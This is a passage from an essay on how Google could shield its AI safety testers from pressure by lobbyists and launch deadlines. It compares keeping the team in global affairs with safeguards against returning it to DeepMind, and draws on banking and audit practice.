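Moving testers and lobbyists into different divisions takes the lobbying executive out of everyday decisions about the testers' tasks, staffing and promotions. The lighter measures restrict particular kinds of interference, but a manager who still runs the team can discourage an awkward test by praising other work. Full separation has greater drawbacks, however. Reorganisations unsettle people, the lobbyists lose easy access to experts, and the new division needs its own senior executive to have influence.

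The company can also carry out the separation badly, by giving the new division's head political duties, lending testers to the lobbying team for months at a time, or leaving the division intact but letting someone else make the decisions. If the testers move from global affairs to product development, their new manager will worry about launch dates instead of legislators. The company therefore still needs the pay rule and the board committee after a full separation, and both have to cover whatever goals the new managers have.

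### Objections

One objection is that isolated enforcers will be honest but ignored. Under the US banking regulators' guidance, independent experts who lack the standing to change a model provide no effective challenge. In the earlier numerical example, a well-informed separate team stopped being the better choice once executives overruled more than three-eighths of its holds.

But a company can give a separate team standing directly, by letting it stop releases and including its head in the meetings where executives plan them. The objection is more convincing when the separate team would have no senior leader or formal power. In that case the team might do better to stay where it is until the company offers both.

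A small company may say that it cannot staff two teams. FINRA accepted a version of this argument. It exempts firms from its rules on who supervises analysts, sets their budget and reviews their drafts if they averaged no more than ten banking deals and $5 million in banking revenue a year over the previous three years. These firms must still shield analysts from pressure, and may not pay them for particular deals or retaliate against them for unfavourable research. A small AI company could likewise begin with the pay rule and the written record, since neither requires extra staff.

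An AI lab too small for two teams could also hire outside testers until it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, used an outside firm for all its internal auditing in 2018, later combined outsiders with its own staff, and did most of the work itself by 2024, according to Gomez and colleagues. This would be riskier for an AI lab, because outside testers may need access to secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Still, such a small lab is unlikely to have many lobbyists, so its testers may face more pressure from a founder who wants to launch than from lobbyists.

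The hardest objection to answer is that the chief executive oversees both groups anyway. Separation doesn't stop a chief executive from pushing for a particular result, but it does help with the many decisions that never reach the chief executive. If a testing team makes 200 judgements a year about which tests to run and how to word the results, and the chief executive hears about ten, separation keeps a lobbying manager out of the other 190.

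For those ten, the testers need someone who does not work for the chief executive. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for internal auditors who are independent of senior managers, report directly to the board and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor could compare the testers' pay goals with the company's rules, read the record of contacts, and ask testers whether anyone had pressured them. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit.

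Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits the cheapest kind, because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but warn that good paperwork can hide bad practice. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, and hackers still got in through known flaws it had not fixed. An AI company's auditor might find a tidy record of contacts and miss the conversations that nobody wrote down. Even if the auditor discovered that the chief executive had overruled the testers for political reasons, the audit would help only if the directors were willing to act.

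### Applying the measures to a 90-person team

The team of about 90 people that Google moved from DeepMind to global affairs, under Kent Walker, makes a good test of these measures.

If the team stays, Google could at least put it with the compliance staff rather than the lobbyists. It did something similar with its Responsible Innovation team, which was in the office of compliance and integrity, within global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

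Google could then stop tying the pay of the testers and their immediate managers to political goals. It could hardly do the same for Walker, because lobbying is part of his job. A committee of Alphabet's board would therefore have to decide the team's leader, pay and budget, and any further transfer. Walker would then have little power over the team, and Google might have trouble explaining why the team should report to him.

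Keeping the record of contacts would take little staff time. If policy staff contacted each of the 90 people about a pending decision once a month, there would be 1,080 contacts a year. At ten minutes each, writing them up would take 180 hours, or about a tenth of one employee's working year. If a compliance officer sat in on every conversation for half an hour, that would take 540 hours, or less than a third of a working year.

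The ban on edits would be harder to apply, because the lawyers who might review the team's drafts may also work for Walker. DeepMind's legal team may have a similar conflict, since Tom Lue manages both that team and DeepMind's public policy staff, if Stanford University's undated profile of him is still accurate. Google would probably need to name a reviewer who answers to the board committee.

Even with these safeguards, the team would be further from Gemini's developers than before. Google would have to guarantee access separately, for example by giving the testers early versions of each model, the plans for the next one, and named contacts among the developers.

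Returning the team to DeepMind would solve much of that problem. When Google moved other responsibility staff into the lab in 2024, it said it wanted them closer to the models. But the pressure to launch would be greater there. In August 2026, Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described the lab as behind schedule. Testers who report to the executive responsible for catching up need at least as much protection from launch goals as testers in global affairs need from political goals.

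A return also wouldn't keep policy staff out of safety decisions. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending a proposal about military uses of AI to Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and nothing had come of it by the time Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. This is one unhappy employee's account, and policy staff are reasonable people to consult about a government contract. But it suggests that a safety concern can still end up with policy managers when it is raised inside the lab.

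| Risk | Team stays in global affairs, with safeguards | Team returns to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbying executive influences its pay, staff or budget | Small, if a board committee controls all three | Small, unless it joins a department that also handles policy |
| Managers press it to approve a launch | Moderate, because product managers can still press it from outside | Large, unless the safeguards also cover launch goals |
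| It learns too late what a new model can do | Large, unless Google guarantees access | Small |
| Its members become biased without noticing | Remains, probably towards the company's political positions | Remains, probably towards release |
| Nobody runs a test that might embarrass Google | Remains | Remains |
| Officials discount its findings | Remains | Smaller, though some will distrust any Google employee |
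| The chief executive overrules it | Remains | Remains |

The best location also differs between the two halves of the team's work. People who test models for weapons risks need early versions, so distance from the developers probably harms them most, and they have the stronger reason to return to DeepMind.

People who study chatbots' psychological effects can do much of their work on products already on sale. Their findings bear directly on bills about chatbots, so a manager who lobbies is a greater danger to them. DeepMind would not be an ideal place for them either, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it, also oversees the Gemini app, whose effects they would be studying.
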